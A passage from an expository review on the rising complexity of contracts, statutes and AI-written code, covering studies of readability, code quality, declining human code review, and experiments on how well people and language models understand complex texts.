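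Companies sometimes fail to read even the contracts they impose on others. David Horton, a specialist in arbitration law, collected 582 contracts in which large companies require customers or workers to settle disputes outside court. According to Hoffman's summary in *Consumer Contracts are Fairly Readable, Suprisingly Sloppy, and Sometimes Irrelevant*, many clauses contained mistakes that hurt the company itself, such as requiring a fee without specifying who must pay it. The text was short enough to check, but evidently nobody had checked it properly. Horton thinks arbitration law has become too complicated for companies to keep up with, while Hoffman suspects careless copying.

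### Why readability scores mislead

Coates also reports that merger agreements became harder to read, with their Flesch-Kincaid score rising from grade 20 to grade 30. The grades are meant to match years of American schooling, so grade 30 would mean 18 years of study after high school. The score is calculated only from average sentence length and average syllables per word, so it doesn't account for what the words mean.

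Coates gives the example of a clause that grants someone a percentage of a company's "fully diluted" shares, a phrase meant to allow for shares the company may issue later. An 11-word version has the best readability score of the three he compares, grade 5.8, but is the most likely to end in a lawsuit because it leaves open which future shares count. A 37-word version specifies which ones count and scores 19.3. Moving the definition into its own sentence lowers that score to 10.6 without changing the legal effect.

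According to Hoffman, the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel tested readability formulas on a very large collection of books and found that the formulas don't agree well with each other. Arbel also used machine learning to compare types of text on a combination of their scores. Consumer contracts were about as readable as magazine articles. Over time they had become shorter and more readable or stayed about the same, while commercial contracts had become longer and more complex. Hoffman, who commented on drafts of the paper, concludes that people should be sceptical of claims that a contract is too hard to read.

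Arbel's comparison relies on a blend of the scores he criticizes. If those scores all mostly reflect word and sentence length, combining them won't show whether a borrower can work out what happens after a missed payment. Still, the comparison suggests that the usual complaint that fine print is unreadable is partly wrong. Consumers may be able to follow each sentence but skip the contract because it is so long.

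### Did cheaper copying cause the growth?

The timing is consistent with the idea that easier copying made merger agreements longer. Coates's sample begins in 1994, about when the American securities regulator started publishing company filings in EDGAR, a searchable online database. From then on, any lawyer could find and copy a competitor's agreement. Agreements grew every few years and eventually more than doubled in length.

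But the Enron scandal, a financial crisis and a surge of shareholder lawsuits also gave lawyers reasons to write more during those two decades. Anything that rose steadily between 1994 and 2014, such as the number of mobile phones, would correlate with the growth of contracts. Because EDGAR opened to everyone, Coates had no comparison group of similar lawyers without access to it. His sample also has no agreements from before the database, so it can't show whether growth sped up when copying became easier.

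The US Code was already growing in the 1930s, when typists produced every draft, so cheap copying isn't necessary for growth. It also doesn't seem to be enough. Congress and the agencies had much the same software after 1998, yet regulations grew more than twice as fast as statutes. The number of structural parts in the Code rose by about 4 percent a year until 2010 and by about 2 percent a year after that, even though computers kept improving.

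Consumer contracts are at least as easy to copy as merger agreements, yet Arbel found that they haven't generally grown longer. But an earlier study of software licences, which Coates cites, found that they grew by about 3.5 percent a year from 2003, though they still averaged fewer than 2,000 words. A missing clause might cost a merger lawyer's client hundreds of millions of dollars, while a software company gains little from a longer licence that customers won't read. These differences fit the economic models, in which complexity depends on what the writer gains from it. Easier copying probably let merger lawyers add clauses they already had reasons to want, but nobody has measured how many they would have left out if they'd had to type them.

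### Into the AI period

Most of these series stop too early to show any effect of AI drafting. Coates's contract data ends in 2014, the comparisons of German and American law end in 2018 and 2019, and the hundred-year series on the US Code ends in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out.

In *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) analysed 1,660 documents of Greek primary legislation from 2019 to 2025 and found 24,360 citation links between laws. They score each law's complexity from 1 to 10 with the formula 3 + 0.6*h* + 0.04*r*, where *h* is the number of hedging phrases such as "subject to" and *r* is the number of references to other laws. A law with five hedges and 50 references would score 8.

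One hedge therefore counts as much as 15 references. Antonakaki and Ioannidis chose these weights to spread the scores across the scale, and they describe them as a calibration choice, not a measurement. The formula also doesn't adjust for length, so a long law will usually score higher than a short one even if it is no more complicated. Researchers could use the underlying counts to compare Greek laws written before and after chatbots became common. They would have to account for the pandemic, which produced much emergency law in the same few years, and find out which laws drafters wrote with AI.

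Any effect of AI drafting on American statutes will take longer to measure. Coupette and colleagues note that the official Code can lag several years behind the law, so a bill that Congress drafted with AI and passed in 2026 may not appear in these counts until near the end of the decade.

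## What happened to codebases and code review once AI wrote the code

The effects of AI drafting can appear in software years before they appear in statutes. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google and Microsoft both disclosed in 2025 that AI wrote more than 20 percent of their new code. Developers also keep records that no legislature has, storing every change to a program with its date and author, and usually the reviewer's name and comments. Projects adopted AI at different times, so researchers can compare those that used it with those that didn't.

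Code is also easier to oversee than law in some ways. A developer can run a program to see whether it works, test it automatically after each change, and undo a recent mistake in minutes. If developers fall behind even with these tools, that is a bad sign for institutions without them, although a parliament produces text far more slowly than a software company.

Programs were already growing too large before AI wrote any of them. From the 1970s, the computer scientist Meir Lehman argued that software must keep changing to stay useful, and that it becomes more complex as it changes unless somebody works to simplify it. These are two of Lehman's laws. In *A Plea for Lean Software* (1995), Niklaus Wirth, who designed the Pascal programming language, complained that text editors had once needed 8,000 bytes of storage and now needed a hundred times as much. He blamed time pressure and suppliers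 who added almost any feature customers asked for. Programmers also import other people's code and rarely remove it. Soto-Valero, Harrand and colleagues examined 9,639 Java packages in 2021 and found that three-quarters of their links to other packages were unnecessary. All this happened without AI, so growth alone is not evidence of an AI effect.

### What researchers measure

Most of the evidence comes from GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. Each project has a repository, which holds its files and their history. To change the code, a developer usually opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can read, comment on, and merge or reject. People normally check new code at this stage, so pull requests are a good place to look for strain on audit capacity.

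Static-analysis tools read code without running it and issue warnings about patterns that often cause trouble, such as an unused variable. Some warnings are false alarms, so the count is best treated as a rough estimate of how much in a project someone should check.

Cognitive complexity is a score for how hard code is to follow. In simplified form, each branch or loop adds one point, plus another for every branch or loop that contains it. A loop followed by a separate "if" scores 2, but a loop with the "if" inside it scores 3, because the reader has to keep track of both at once. Researchers usually add up the scores for a whole project, so the total rises as the project gets longer, even if no part gets harder to read. The score also misses most connections between distant files, which are like a housing subsidy that counts a tax credit as income.

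### Projects that took up AI

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, compared 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with 1,380 similar projects. They dated each adoption from a settings file that some Cursor users add to their project, and the comparison projects had no such file. For each measure, they used difference-in-differences, subtracting the change in the comparison projects from the change in the Cursor projects over the same months after adoption.

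The Cursor projects added several times as much code as expected in the first month, but the increase disappeared after two months. Static-analysis warnings rose by 30 percent on average and cognitive complexity by 42 percent, and both stayed high. Most of this came from the amount of new code. In a second model that adjusted for each project's size and pace, Cursor raised complexity by only about 9 percent and had no significant effect on warnings. On these measures, AI made the code much longer but only slightly more complex for its size. This is the milder form of the second of the five steps, because the work of checking the code grows roughly in line with its length.

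He and colleagues also found that complexity slows later work. Their model implies that a project whose complexity doubled would add about 39 percent fewer lines the next month. (The paper gives 64.5 percent, which doesn't follow from its own coefficient.) Even so, complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel the boost from Cursor, so it can't be the main reason the boost disappeared. The researchers suspect that many developers became frustrated and used Cursor less. If so, the added complexity stayed in the code after the boost ended.

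At least half of the projects had three or fewer contributors, so many probably had little formal review. Large organizations might catch more problems before merging code, or they might produce more code than their reviewers can handle.

In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) applied much the same method to autonomous agents, which can take a task, edit many files and open a pull request by themselves. They reported that warnings rose by about 18 percent and cognitive complexity by about 39 percent across two groups of projects combined. In the 401 projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool, developers added 77 percent more lines, and complexity rose by 35 percent. In the 117 projects that had already used AI code editors, output didn't rise significantly after the first agent arrived, but complexity rose by 43 percent. The increase in warnings was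 statistically significant only in the first group.

The second group's code became more complex without any clear increase in the amount written, which would be the more worrying result if agents caused it. But this group had only 73 comparison projects, and its complexity was already unusually high two months before the first pull request by an agent. Something else had started the rise, possibly the AI editors these projects were already using.

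### What individual AI changes left behind

Liu and colleagues examined individual commits, or saved sets of edits, because comparisons of whole projects can't show which problems AI introduced. They studied 302,579 commits from 6,299 projects, choosing commits that named an AI tool as author or co-author. They ran checking tools on the affected files just before and just after each commit, which let them attribute new problems to that commit.

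About 9 percent of the commits introduced a problem, but those that did introduced 17 on average. Nearly 90 percent of the problems were "code smells", untidy code that makes a program harder to maintain but doesn't stop it from working. Another 6 percent were errors that could make the program fail, and 5 percent were possible security weaknesses. In Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting web pages, the AI agent Devin wrote a line that used an undefined variable. The program crashed whenever it reached that line, and the maintainer took 42 days to fix it.

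The AI commits also cleaned up code, removing 439,817 code smells, slightly more than the 432,748 they added. But they introduced more errors than they fixed, and about one and a half times as many security problems as they fixed. Tidying code often requires reading only the lines involved, while avoiding an error can require understanding the rest of the program.

Of the problems that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7 percent were still in the latest version of the code. The share was 21.3 percent for problems less than three months old and 22.8 percent for those more than nine months old. Developers may therefore remove most problems early and leave the rest indefinitely, though the two groups come from different periods and partly from different projects. Some problems disappeared only because somebody deleted or rewrote the code around them. Two of the researchers checked a sample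 of the flagged problems by hand and found that about 14 percent were not real. The study has no matching sample of human commits, so it can't show whether people would have left fewer problems behind.

The usual tools for finding duplicate code look for repeated text, so they miss cases where an AI model writes a new function that does the same job as an old one in different words. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, looked for such cases in 617 pull requests to crewAI, a toolkit for building AI agents. They used a model to convert each function into a list of numbers representing what it does, compared every new function with those already in the project, and scored each pull request by its closest match. Pull requests by agents averaged 0.29 and those by people 0.15, a ratio of 1.87. Whoever maintains the code next may change one copy of a duplicate and miss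 the other, as could happen with the licence fee that the dog law stated in two sections.

Huang and colleagues also used software to classify the emotions in reviewers' comments on 3,858 pull requests to Python projects. Reviewers showed less anger and disgust towards agents' work than towards people's. The researchers suggest that AI code looks so plausible that reviewers relax and miss the duplication. Reviewers may instead see no point in getting angry with a machine. The duplication scores come from one project and the comments from many, so nobody has shown that reviewers responded mildly to the changes that duplicated existing code.

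### Are agents worse than people?

The largest direct comparison is more favourable to AI. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, collected 33,596 pull requests from five agents and 4,027 from people, and followed the merged ones for 90 days. Developers reverted, or undid, 11.5 percent of the human changes, compared with 6.1 percent for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5 percent for Devin. GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were all close to the human rate. A pattern associated with security weaknesses appeared in 2.9 percent of agents' pull requests and 4.6 percent of people's. Claude Code's rate was higher, at 9.5 percent, but its typical pull request was more than nine times as long as a person's.

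People may have given the agents easier or better-specified tasks. Reviewers also filtered the agents' work more heavily before it could be reverted. By Kraishan's counts, 57 percent of Copilot's pull requests and 46 percent of Devin's were never merged, compared with 24 percent of those from people. Most of the agents' pull requests came from projects that supplied none from people, so differences between projects may explain part of the result.

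In *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan to compare human and AI code written for the same tasks. They will return old projects to the state they were in before developers fixed a known problem, have AI agents fix it, and compare the two versions. All the human fixes will date from before 2021, so that no AI agent wrote them. However, the models may have seen some of those fixes in training, which would make the agents look more capable than they are.

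Kraishan's results are compatible with the rise in warnings and complexity across whole projects. If AI changes are about as good as human ones but there are many more of them, a project accumulates problems faster.

| Study | AI tools covered | Period | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, on Cursor | Cursor, with a choice of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models | January 2024 to August 2025 | Similar projects without Cursor |
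| Agarwal and colleagues, on agents | Ten agents, including Codex, Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google's Jules | January 2024 to November 2025 | Similar projects without agents |
| Liu and colleagues | Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin | Mostly January 2024 to March 2026 | No human group |
| Huang and colleagues | Codex, Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Devin | Mostly 2025 | Human pull requests |
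| Kraishan | Codex, Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Devin | December 2024 to July 2025 | Human pull requests |

None of these studies separates its results by model version, and most of the code they cover is at least a year old. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the error rates are probably out of date, but AI still writes code faster than people can read it.

### A company that set out to double its output

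*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on human review. It covers an unnamed mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company put no limit on how much its developers could spend on AI tools. They used Cursor at first and then mainly Claude Code. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 during this period, but the company's logs don't record which model wrote what.

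The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which allows for people adopting AI at different times. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. A direct comparison of AI users with everyone else would have been misleading because the early users had been far more productive than their colleagues even before they adopted AI. The design assumes that adopters' output would have changed in the same way as their colleagues' if they hadn't adopted AI. Adopters' output wasn't trending upward beforehand, which supports the assumption, but some may have changed how they worked for other reasons in the month they adopted AI.

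Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The study's main estimate is that AI had made each developer about 1.5 times as productive by then, measured in pull requests. Two other methods put the average increase since adoption at 14 to 18 percent, and neither result was statistically significant at the usual level. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the rise did not come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces.

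The company's codebase grew from about 4 million lines to 6.5 million between 2024 and 2026. He and colleagues mention the growth as background and don't estimate how much of it AI caused. At five seconds a line, one person could read the extra 2.5 million lines in a little under two working years, and several hundred engineers could split the reading at about ten hours each.

As with statutes, net growth understates how much there was to read. The average developer changed about 5,200 lines a month before the mandate and 12,500 in April 2026. Reading that much once would take 7 hours a month at the earlier rate and 17 at the later one, which is roughly a tenth of a developer's working time. Much of the code went unread. Careful checking takes much longer than one reading, but the company could probably have had people look at every change if it had been willing to give up some of its extra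 output.

### Who reviewed the code

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, leaving about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share with any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share with AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent, passing the human share soon after the mandate.

The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented also fell, from about 39 to 21 percent. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many changes as before without commenting.

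The total amount of human review increased, even though the share of pull requests receiving it fell. Out of every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 39 received a written human review and 11 received no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in the earlier period. About 65 of those 310 received a written human review and 99 received no human review, so the number of changes that only the author and a machine had examined rose about ninefold. This company fits the third of the five steps well, in which audit capacity fails to keep pace.

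Changes that did go to a human reviewer took longer. Comparing pull requests by the same developer in the same month, and adjusting for size, He and colleagues found that those labelled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer from first human review to merging. They also drew slightly more comments but no more rounds of revision. Across the company, the slowest tenth of changes with a written human review took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, compared with about 63 before volume rose sharply. Overall waiting times fell only because the company sent fewer changes through careful human review.

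Open-source projects may have moved the other way. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, looked at agent-written pull requests that public GitHub projects had merged. In mid-2025, more than half had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen towards 14 percent, the rate for human-written changes. Volunteers who maintain a project have no output target and can turn away code they don't want to read.

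That trend depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40 percent of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the one who had asked the agent to write it. The corresponding figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5 percent. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if the person who instructed the agent counts as a reviewer, but less if that person counts as the author. The same question will arise when a minister's office has AI draft a bill and then approves the draft itself.

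### Why so few changes were undone

Reverts, which undo earlier changes, made up a slightly smaller share of the company's pull requests at the end of the period than at the start. That share should have risen if weaker review had let many more faults through. After allowing for how busy they were, developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

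Quality may really have held up. AI reviewers examined most changes and may have caught the mistakes that people used to catch. The models that wrote the code were also improving. Some of the human review that disappeared may never have done much for quality, since about half of all pull requests were already getting silent approvals before the mandate.

But developers revert a change only if they notice the harm, trace it to that change and find it easier to undo than to repair. A duplicated function can work until someone corrects one copy and forgets the other. In December 2024, Devin wrote a web-search tool that would wait forever if a server never replied. The flaw would cause no trouble until that happened, and it was still there when Liu and colleagues checked the latest version. By the time developers notice a flaw, other code may depend on the faulty part, so that removing it causes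 new faults, much as repealing a tax credit can disrupt a housing subsidy. AI also makes repairs easier, so developers may now patch mistakes that they would once have reverted.

The company's figures contain a hint of this. At the level of AI use reached by April 2026, developers were making 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before but only 2.1 times as many new features. Either AI was helping them fix old bugs or they were fixing new ones. He and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they had no access to the company's bug reports.

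The study's evidence makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, at least over the first ten months. A slow decline would show up in outages, security failures and the time developers take to change code they didn't write, none of which the study measures. Other researchers have run a controlled trial of how long developers take to change AI-assisted code written by someone else.

### Much more code, slightly more software

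So far, the extra code has led to a much smaller increase in software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers from 2022 to 2026. The developers first used Copilot's autocomplete, which suggests code as they type, and later used agents from Copilot, Claude and Codex. The researchers matched each new user with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI.

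Developers who used all the types of AI tool wrote about 17 times as many lines of code as they would have without them. They made 2.8 times as many commits and worked on 1.5 times as many projects, but they published only 1.3 times as many releases, meaning packaged versions of a program. New apps appeared faster in several app stores, but total use of new apps in the three months after launch didn't rise.

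Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop-off to the work people still have to do in reviewing the code, combining it and preparing the release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human work at the next stage. Suppose, for example, that code and human effort matter equally at one stage, and each starts at 1. The stage's output is then (½*a*^(−3) + ½*h*^(−3))^(−1/3), where *a* is the amount of code and *h* is human effort. Doubling the code while effort stays the same raises output by 21 percent, and even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26 percent.

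Part of the drop-off may have simpler causes. Developers can now write experiments and personal tools they never intend to publish, and some of the extra code may be too poor to release. The researchers couldn't measure quality directly, and their data doesn't cover software that companies build for their own use, the kind most like an institution's internal rules.

Still, if people are the bottleneck, they limit how much unexamined code reaches the public, as Curl and colleagues expected them to do in legal work. The company with the doubling target relieved its bottleneck by letting software review and sometimes approve changes. Other firms will be tempted to do the same, because the more code is waiting for human review, the more output they could gain. If even a small part of the seventeenfold increase in code is reaching users, each release now contains much more to check.

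### What machine reviewers can find

The fourth of the five steps is that machine readers won't close this gap. The company's records can't be used to test that, because they cover how often AI reviewed a change but not how many faults it caught or missed. Better evidence comes from SQLite, a small database program inside nearly every smartphone. In November 2024, Google reported that its AI agent Big Sleep had found an exploitable security flaw in it. SQLite's code is public, so anyone could have looked for the flaw, and the project's own automated tests had missed it.

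AI is well suited to this kind of search because researchers can check a reported flaw by trying the attack on a test machine. There is usually no comparable check when a model reports no flaws, except in the few programs that come with a formal proof. The SQLite case doesn't show how many flaws the agent overlooked, or how many false alarms the researchers had to rule out first.

Attackers can use the same models to search the same code. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw on the day Google reported it, before the flaw reached an official release, so it never put users at risk. When a flaw is already in software that people use, somebody has to prepare a fix and users have to install it before attackers exploit the flaw.

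## Experiments on whether people and machines understand complex texts

Researchers have to test readers to learn how much of a text people understand, because word counts and complexity scores describe only the text. They have done this with contracts, bank rules and code, usually by giving one person a short text or task for a few hours at most. They have also tested AI models as readers.

### Sentences that interrupt themselves

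Contracts might be hard to read because law involves difficult ideas, or because lawyers write badly. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2022) tried to separate these explanations in *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language*. They found that contracts used rare words, passive verbs and unusual capital letters far more often than ordinary English, such as newspapers and film scripts. Contracts also had far more centre-embedding, where one clause sits in the middle of another.

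An invented example is "A tenant who receives a notice that a landlord whose licence has expired has signed need not reply." The reader has to keep the tenant in mind for thirteen words before learning what the tenant need not do. The rule is much easier to follow as "If a landlord's licence has expired, a tenant need not reply to a notice that the landlord has signed."

Martínez and colleagues then tested how well 108 people understood and remembered excerpts from contracts. Even experienced readers did worse when the excerpts had these features, and centre-embedding harmed recall the most. The plain versions expressed the same legal ideas, so the ideas alone can't explain the difference.

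The researchers later gave the same tasks to 105 American lawyers, according to MIT News' *Even lawyers don't like legalese* (2023). Non-lawyers had typically recalled about 38 percent of a document in legalese and 45 to 50 percent of a plain version. Lawyers recalled about 45 percent of the legalese and just over 50 percent of the plain version. Non-lawyers therefore recalled about as much of the plain version as lawyers did of the legalese, although both groups still forgot about half of it even in plain English.

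These results are about reading difficulty, not complexity. Someone could remember every word of the tangled dog law and still not know what the 75-year-old owes.

### Why people write legalese

In a second experiment, more than 100 other lawyers rated legalese and plain versions of contract excerpts. They judged the plain versions better written and just as enforceable, and thought clients would be more likely to accept them. Gibson concluded that lawyers would like to change how they write.

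Ken Adams, who teaches contract drafting, disputed this in *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese*, a post on his blog Adams Drafting. He argued that the printed example of legalese was far more archaic than a normal contract. It used the phrase "inter se", which he found in only 21 contracts filed on EDGAR in 60 days, while more than 9,000 used "hereunder". Lawyers could easily reject such an example and still be attached to their own habits. Adams also thought it pointless to ask about enforceability, since two versions with the same meaning should be equally enforceable.

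Adams added that the excerpt left out the phrases that cause the most trouble, such as "indemnify and hold harmless". Many lawyers think these have a special legal effect and would be reluctant to give them up. The researchers could hardly have included them, because lawyers would then have disagreed about whether the plain version meant the same thing. Adams sells drafting courses and templates, but his objection is good. The experiment shows that lawyers prefer plain English when they believe nothing is at stake, and they rarely believe that about a real contract.

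In *Even Laypeople Use Legalese*, Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2024) investigated how legalese gets into documents. They asked 200 Americans without legal training to write laws against crimes such as arson and drunk driving, and stories about people committing the same crimes. Half the time, participants received all the details at once. The rest of the time, they wrote a first draft and then had to add more details.

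The laws contained more centre-embedding than the stories. A law might need more conditions than a story, so in a second experiment 80 people wrote either a law or an explanation of the same law for foreign tourists. The laws were again more convoluted. Having to revise a draft made no detectable difference.

Martínez and colleagues call their explanation the magic spell hypothesis. A spell is supposed to change the world, and its odd wording sets it apart from ordinary sentences. In a pilot study, people asked to write a spell rhymed in 59 percent of their sentences, compared with 2 percent when they described a magical event. The researchers think convoluted wording similarly marks a law as official. But participants who wrote convoluted laws may simply have imitated laws they had seen, without thinking about authority.

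The result also doesn't rule out copying as a cause of convoluted contracts. Participants revised their own short drafts once, a few minutes after writing them, whereas merger lawyers have been adding clauses to one another's agreements for decades.

This is fairly good news for AI drafting. A model trained on old statutes may well imitate their style, but it can also untangle a sentence at almost no cost if asked. Of the things that make institutions hard to understand, convoluted sentences are probably the easiest for AI to fix.

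### Applying a rule to a bank

Someone can understand every sentence of a rule and still make mistakes when applying it. Colliard and Georg (2022), in *Measuring Regulatory Complexity*, treat a regulation as an algorithm that takes a bank as input, follows a fixed series of steps, and produces a decision, such as how much capital the bank must have. This lets them adapt measures that computer scientists already use for programs. These measures classify words by their function in the algorithm, such as naming something ("loan") or performing a step ("if" or "exceeds").

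Basel I, the 1988 international agreement on bank capital, shows why this can be more informative than length. A bank multiplies the value of each asset by a risk weight, which is zero for most rich countries' government bonds, 50 percent for home loans and 100 percent for loans to companies. A bank with $40 million in these government bonds, $100 million in home loans and $50 million in company loans has risk-weighted assets of $100 million. It needs capital of at least 8 percent of that, or $8 million.

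Suppose a regulator added one sentence: "Home loans above 80 percent of the property's value have a weight of 100 percent unless insured." The text would barely grow, but the bank would need to know the value of every house and which loans are insured. If half its home loans were above the limit and uninsured, its risk-weighted assets would rise to $125 million and its required capital to $10 million.

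Colliard and Georg calculated their measures for Basel I and for the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform of 2010. To validate the measures, they ran experiments that asked people to calculate risk-weighted assets under various rules. This task comes closer to testing legibility than a memory test does, because participants had to work out what a rule does to a particular bank.

It also depends on having a right answer, so a measure that works here may not work for a phrase like "reasonable efforts". Software can do the arithmetic for capital rules, so people mainly need to judge whether the result is sensible. An AI model could help by applying a proposed rule to a thousand imaginary banks and picking out the strangest results.

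### Changing code that someone wrote with AI

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled trial of how long developers take to change code that someone else wrote with AI assistance. In late 2024, 76 developers added a feature to RecipeFinder, a small Java web application. Of these, 39 used AI assistants and 37 did not. Another 75 developers then each received one of these versions at random and added a further feature without AI assistance. Nearly all the participants were professionals.

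Developers who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, and those who inherited code written without AI took 173. Times varied so much within each group that the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.56). The quality of the finished code was also nearly the same, at 8.49 and 8.44 on a scale from 1 to 10. The developers who wrote the original code had finished about 31 percent faster with AI, so they seem to have saved time without making more work for the next person.

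But the trial could have missed a moderate slowdown. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The researchers calculated that they had an 80 percent chance of detecting a large effect, 57 percent for a medium one and only 17 percent for a small one.

Borg and colleagues also let people who preferred AI use it in the first stage, rather than assigning it at random, so they were comparing code that AI enthusiasts wrote with AI to code that others wrote without it. They adjusted for Java skill in part of their analysis, but the two groups may have differed in other ways.

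### Why real projects can still get worse

The GitHub studies found higher complexity in projects that adopted AI, but most of the increase came from the amount of new code. Borg and colleagues gave everyone the same small task, so their trial mainly tested whether AI-assisted code is harder to work with when there isn't much of it. This difference may explain why the results seem to conflict.

Four AI users each added more than 2,000 lines, while nobody without AI added more than 660. One of the four added 10,788 lines, about 90 percent of them comments, tests and a large styling library, and still earned one of the best quality scores. Borg and colleagues warn that a project can become too big to manage even when every file in it is easy to maintain.

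A trial with only one handover also can't show harm that builds up over many changes. In the second stage, 55 percent of developers who inherited AI-assisted code made an already complicated part of the program worse, compared with 31 percent of the others. Typically, the search function already had branches for a recipe's name and cooking time, and they added one for its cost. The developers who inherited AI-assisted code also removed such problems more often (20 percent against 9 percent). One more branch does little harm, but if each of twenty successive changes made the next one 5 percent slower, a change at the end would take more than two and a half times as long as at the start. In this trial, the first 5 percent slowdown would be about nine minutes, far too little to detect.

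The tools have changed as well. Most participants used GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT or Cursor, and none gave the whole task to an autonomous agent. Newer agents write better code but also much more of it. The next developer would now probably use AI too, so a trial of changes made by hand is becoming less relevant to how long maintenance takes, though it still helps show whether people could take over if they had to.

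### Learning while AI does the work

People also need to understand the code they approve. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested developers on code they had just written. They recruited 52 mostly junior engineers who knew the programming language Python but not Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Participants had 35 minutes to write two features with Trio. One group had an AI assistant that could see their code and write the correct answer on request, while the control group worked without it. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

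The AI group averaged 50 percent and the group without AI averaged 67 percent. If scores follow a bell curve, the average AI user would rank at about the 23rd percentile of those who worked without it. AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The widest gap was on questions about finding and explaining errors, the skill a reviewer most needs. Participants without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which the researchers think is how they learned.

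Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so it had little reason to want this result. In its own published account of the study, it divides the AI users into six groups by how they used the assistant.

| How participants used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
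| Had AI find and fix their errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |

These groups are tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant. The two people with the highest scores may simply have been more curious. But larger experiments have found a similar pattern. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), an overview of randomized studies, describes a set of trials with 1,222 participants. AI helped people while they had it but lowered their later unassisted performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The drop occurred mostly among those who asked for solutions rather than hints.

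The same overview includes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which AI helped people learn. Among 211 participants, those with access to an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a supervised test they took without it, enough to move an average person to about the 61st percentile. Most of the gain remained a week later. People who had asked for explanations gained the most, while those who had used the assistant to produce text lost their gains once they no longer had it.

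AI can therefore add to audit capacity or use it up, depending largely on what people ask it for. Employers influence what they ask for. The company that aimed to double its merged pull requests gave its developers a good reason to ask for finished code, and nobody there had a target for understanding it.

### From one reader to an institution

These experiments exaggerate some of the difficulties institutions face. The participants were reading the text for the first time, whereas a tax lawyer may work with the same few hundred sections for thirty years and ask colleagues about the rest. An institution can also divide a long text among specialists, so no single person's score measures how much the institution understands.

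Other features make the tests too easy. An experimenter chooses the passage and asks questions about it, but a legislator with a 300,000-word bill has to work out which passages matter. The link between the tax credit and the housing subsidy would not appear in an excerpt from either law. Shen and Tamkin told participants to expect a quiz, while people who approve contracts rarely face one. In the trial by Borg and colleagues, two-thirds of those assigned to the second stage never submitted a valid solution, but a bank's staff can't decline to maintain its payment system.

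These experiments also can't measure slow effects, such as a shortage of senior staff who can find errors. Contractor and Reyes's one-week follow-up is long for this kind of research. Researchers can't randomly assign constitutions the way they assign AI assistants, and no quiz can show whether people who understand a harmful rule have the power to change it.

### The case for machine readers

Hardly anyone reads consumer contracts, so companies can put harsh terms in them without losing customers. Arbel and Becher argued in *Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers* (2022) that language models could solve this problem. These "smart readers" could put a contract into simple language, adapt it to a particular customer, explain its terms and rank it against others.

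Ranking could matter most, because it would require the least from the customer. A tenant who learned that a lease was worse than nine out of ten similar ones could look elsewhere without understanding a single clause. If enough tenants did this, landlords would have a reason to offer better terms.

In *How Smart are Smart Readers?*, Arbel and Becher (2023) tested how well models from OpenAI and Anthropic could simplify contracts and privacy policies from companies such as Netflix, Google and Airbnb. One version of their abstract, reproduced by the consumer group Public Citizen, says the models cut the length by 49 percent. The other gives 66.9 percent and says this saved nearly 15 minutes of reading. According to both versions, the models turned college-level texts into ones that fifth-grade students could read.

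That last claim applies to the best model, not the typical one. According to a computer-generated summary on Arbel's website, the models lowered the reading level by an average of only 1.47 school grades, and some made the text harder. An early version of Claude did best, reaching grade 5.4. Arbel has criticized these readability scores elsewhere, and they don't measure whether the shorter text is correct.

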